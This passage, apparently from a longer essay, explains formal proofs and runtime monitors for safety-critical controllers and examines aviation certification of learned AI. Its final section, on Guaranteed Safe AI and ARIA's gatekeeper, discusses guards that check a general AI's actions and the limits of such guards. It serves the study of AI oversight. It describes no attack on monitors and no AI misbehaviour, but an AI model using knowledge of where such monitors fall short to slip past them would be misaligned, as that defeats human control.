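He first tries to prove that the flag goes up whenever either computer is wrong. The tool takes a twentieth of a second to find a counterexample, in which both computers fail in the same cycle and give the same wrong command. When only one computer fails, the proof succeeds. He therefore adds the assumption that *two faulty computers give different outputs*.

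Next, he adds the component that distributes the sensor data, which may also fail. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, is 50 m from the obstacle, and should brake. The first computer receives a distance of 60 m and correctly calculates that the car may accelerate. The second receives 50 m but makes an error and also commands acceleration. The checker receives two equal commands and does nothing. The new assumption is that *different inputs lead to different outputs*.

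With both assumptions in place, Rushby checks the full claim, and the tool finds another failure. The distributor can send 60 m to both computers when the obstacle is 50 m away. Both computers then work perfectly and agree, and the car accelerates towards the obstacle. Rushby therefore adds a third assumption, that *when both computers receive the same input, it is the right one*. The proof then succeeds, and Rushby shows that leaving out any of the three assumptions brings back a counterexample.

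Each assumption needs its own evidence. For the first, engineers have to look for causes that could affect both computers, such as a shared power supply, and estimate how often independent faults would happen to match. Two copies of one program would also share its bugs. The second assumption is false for the car, which brakes fully at both 20 m and 21 m, so the checker has to compare the inputs as well as the outputs. The third requires a study of the distributor, because a weak voltage can lie between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one computer reads a 0 and the other a 1. Rushby notes that such faults occur more often than most people realise.

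The exercise also shows that the method can miss assumptions about components left out of the model. The second and third assumptions appeared only after Rushby had added the distributor to the model. The model does not include a power supply, so a failed proof could not have revealed that the two computers need separate power supplies.

### Multiplying reliability by the chance of perfection

A proof usually leaves some doubt, and an authority may want to know how much. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, develop a way to quantify this doubt. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand.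 The second is hard-wired and much simpler, and might plausibly contain no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs. A reliability of 0.999 means that a system fails about once in 1,000 demands, whereas a 0.999 probability of perfection means that about one in 1,000 similarly developed systems would ever fail.

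The failure rates of two systems can't be multiplied to get the failure rate of the pair, because separately written programs tend to fail together. If both systems fail on the same one demand in a thousand, the pair also fails once in a thousand demands, rather than the once in a million that multiplying would give.

A reliability and a probability of perfection can be multiplied. Let A be the reliable system and B the possibly perfect one:

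1. The pair fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and doesn't vary with the demand. If the probability that A fails is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time.
4. The probability that the pair fails is at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a reliability of 0.999999.

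This figure is an average over the systems that might have been built. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the pair never fails, and in the remaining case it may fail once in a thousand demands. An operator can't tell from the figure which kind of pair it has bought.

The calculation also treats both probabilities as known. In practice, an assessor is uncertain about both, and the uncertainties may be correlated. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood the plant, in which case A would fail on 10% of demands and B would have a 10% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, both are flawless. Each probability then averages 0.001, but the bound on joint failure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the averages would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

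Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C for everything that could defeat both systems at once, which gives a bound of roughly

**C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).**

Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better evidence about A and B could reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay above 10⁻⁵ because of C. They report that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes. They suggest that claims of extreme reliability may deserve suspicion, or that the single term C may be too crude because it combines real common failures with links between an assessor's beliefs.

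The probability of perfection is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. A proof is strong evidence of perfection but does not establish it, because the specification used in the proof may be faulty.

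### A monitor that can start the adaptation

The same reasoning applies to a guard around an adaptive controller, with the controller as A and the monitor as B. Suppose the controller would break a safety rule once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The rule is then broken at most once in ten million hours on average, not counting failures of parts that the two share, such as sensors. That rate is still a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation allows for catastrophic failures, so the system needs a good controller even with a guard.

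The monitor can also raise a false alarm, and here no second system can compensate for the mistake. The consequences depend on what the alarm triggers. In a Simplex guard, a false alarm is usually only a nuisance because it switches control to a verified backup. Rushby, by contrast, expects an airliner to fly with conventional controls and switch to adaptive ones only when the conventional ones are inadequate, for example after severe damage. A false alarm would then switch a healthy aircraft to the only controller that could not be fully verified.

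An authority might accept an uncertain adaptive controller on an aircraft that would otherwise crash. It would be far stricter about the switch, which is present on every flight. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that, if a false alarm would have serious consequences, the monitor may need a probability of imperfection as low as 10⁻⁶ with respect to false alarms. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm only about once in 1,000 hours, a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ is enough to give the same rate of one false alarm in a million hours.

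Rushby proposes to derive the switch to adaptive control from the safety case. The case lists the assumptions the conventional controls depend on, and the aircraft would switch only when it detected that one had failed. This gives a principled reason for the switch, but only if the list is complete and precise. A vague assumption such as "the aircraft is flying normally" would trigger adaptation in rough weather.

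A claim that a monitor is perfect also doesn't cover the choice of what to monitor. On American Airlines flight 903, the check on the roll rate worked as specified and still blanked the displays, because a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such a sign is right in some situations and wrong in others, so it has to be assessed for reliability rather than perfection. For the A340's fuel system, they would monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. An uneven distribution would show up much earlier than a nearly empty tank, and they expect few false alarms.

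### Four gaps between the theorem and the vehicle

The proof relies on assumptions about the plant, such as "the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s²". This is itself a claim about "always", so the proof replaces one claim that testing can't settle with another, but the new one is easier to support. Braking force is a single physical quantity that depends on things like temperature and wear, usually gradually. Tests at two temperatures are therefore evidence about the temperatures in between, and the designer can add a margin, which isn't possible for software.

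This answer is much weaker for a damaged aircraft, because nobody has measured how it flies. The proof can then cover only a stated range of damage, and something else has to detect when the damage is outside that range. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise asks how an operator will detect falling performance and changes in the data after deployment.

**The unsafe set and the real hazards.** A safety proof covers only the hazards included in the unsafe set. For example, a theorem may show that a car with a guard never hits what is in front of it. The theorem remains true even if the car brakes fully for a drifting plastic bag and is hit from behind. No one can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and a proof about an incomplete list may give people more confidence than it should.

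Defenders of proof rightly answer that every method needs a definition of failure, and that a written list at least gives reviewers something to criticise. But in a test on a real road, an observer will notice a rear-end collision even if nobody thought to list it. Road tests are therefore worth running even when the proof is sound, and should include situations that the hazard list doesn't mention.

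**The sensors and the state.** The proof for the car takes d and v as given. If a camera and a neural network supply d, the theorem may not cover the hardest part of the system, since nobody can write a formula for which images contain an obstacle. The usual reply is that the proof turns a vague demand for good perception into a precise one that testers can measure, for example that the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 m.

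Even a network that passes a large test may still make frequent errors. Suppose it meets the 2 m limit on 30,000 independent test images. By the 3/n rule, this supports an error rate below one in 10,000 images. At two decisions per second, the car uses 7,200 images an hour, so the bound still allows about 0.7 bad readings every hour. The next image may correct a bad reading, but if the car misjudges an obstacle once, it may well misjudge it again half a second later. A designer can give the guard a separate, simpler sensor, such as radar, but would then have to show that the two rarely fail together. The software that processes sensor data can also fail. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data, which had no independent backup.

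**The code and the model.** Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft. The conversion, the compiler and rounding can each make the running code behave slightly differently from the model in the proof. Of the gaps between a proof and the real system, this is the one engineers know best how to close. They can generate the monitor from the proved model, compile it with a verified compiler, include the rounding in the analysis and test the result on the actual hardware. These steps are more practical for a guard with one formula than for a large network, which is another reason to apply the proof to the guard.

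### What aviation authorities accept

Proofs are already accepted in the certification of ordinary aircraft software. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, its notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify every assumption. The developer must still run some tests on the target computer. The supplement suits a fixed braking rule or a monitor, but it doesn't supply the missing requirements for a controller that learns.

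EASA has developed "learning assurance" for learned systems. The developer must show that the training data suit the intended conditions, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the network performs well on new data. EASA acknowledges that conventional requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves.

Aviation ranks components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only if no part of them is at level A or B, and only if developers trained them offline on labelled examples. The network used in flight must be a fixed version, and changing the computer it runs on requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

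These limits still allow some use of a guard. Littlewood and Rushby note that aircraft guidelines already suggest building a level A system from a level C main channel and a level A monitor. A learned controller with a conventional monitor might fit this pattern. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the required level merely because the learned part belongs to a larger system, so the applicant would have to justify the lower level.

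EASA has also tried formal methods on a learned component. With Collins Aerospace, it studied a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, ForMuLA, 2023). They examined properties such as stability, meaning that a small change in the input changes the estimate only slightly, and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimated life. Network verifiers can check such properties, but none of these properties concerns a closed loop. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors and formal analysis of networks among the methods being explored. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA currently sets objectives without official guidance on which tools and methods would meet them.

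Binding European rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present, and took comments until August (EASA, 2026). Including reinforcement learning doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, because a controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then be frozen before flight.

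The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications. According to a summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA plans to approve only learned AI at first, starting with low-risk functions. In one early project, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

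Industry is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible for it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. By late October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

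Neither authority therefore plans to include learning in operation in its first approvals. A manufacturer may retrain a network on the ground and submit the new version, but it can't yet count on an established approval route for a controller that changes its own weights in flight. Rushby observed in 2009 that adaptive systems had not reached civil aviation, partly because certification had no provision for behaviour unknown in advance. A manufacturer would still have to submit the safety case he proposed to the authority as an alternative way to comply. The proofs for adaptive controllers would strengthen that case if the authority accepted their assumptions about the damaged aircraft.

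### The same structure for general-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes applying this kind of argument to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the AI will meet the specification or a bound on the probability that it will violate it. For the car, these three parts would be the equations of motion, the condition d ≥ 0 and a theorem prover.

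Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up in 2024. Its plan was to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", which would check another AI's actions against a mathematical model of a particular task. The gatekeeper has the same function as the guards described earlier. Trial applications were planned in areas such as energy networks, where engineers already have good models.

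The main objection is that no adequate world model or specification exists for the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that living things and societies are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. A car's guard needs a distance and a speed, but a guard for an AI that gives advice would have to predict how readers will act on the advice, and someone would have to define "harm" precisely enough to use in a theorem.

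Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can cover one task rather than everything. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities where knowledge is poor, and yield a bound on the risk where certainty is impossible. They also expect AI to help write the models and specifications, which people would then review. If observations depart from the model, the system can switch to a safer mode, as a car would when its monitor detects a wet road.

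The reply is convincing for tasks like those in the earlier sections, such as balancing a power grid, where the state is measurable and engineers agree on what counts as a failure. It is much less convincing for a general assistant. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but Sosso and colleagues found errors in half the specifications of a programming benchmark, which suggests that stating the right claim to prove is hard even for short programs. A gatekeeper that allowed only actions it could prove safe would also have to refuse most of what people ask a general assistant to do.
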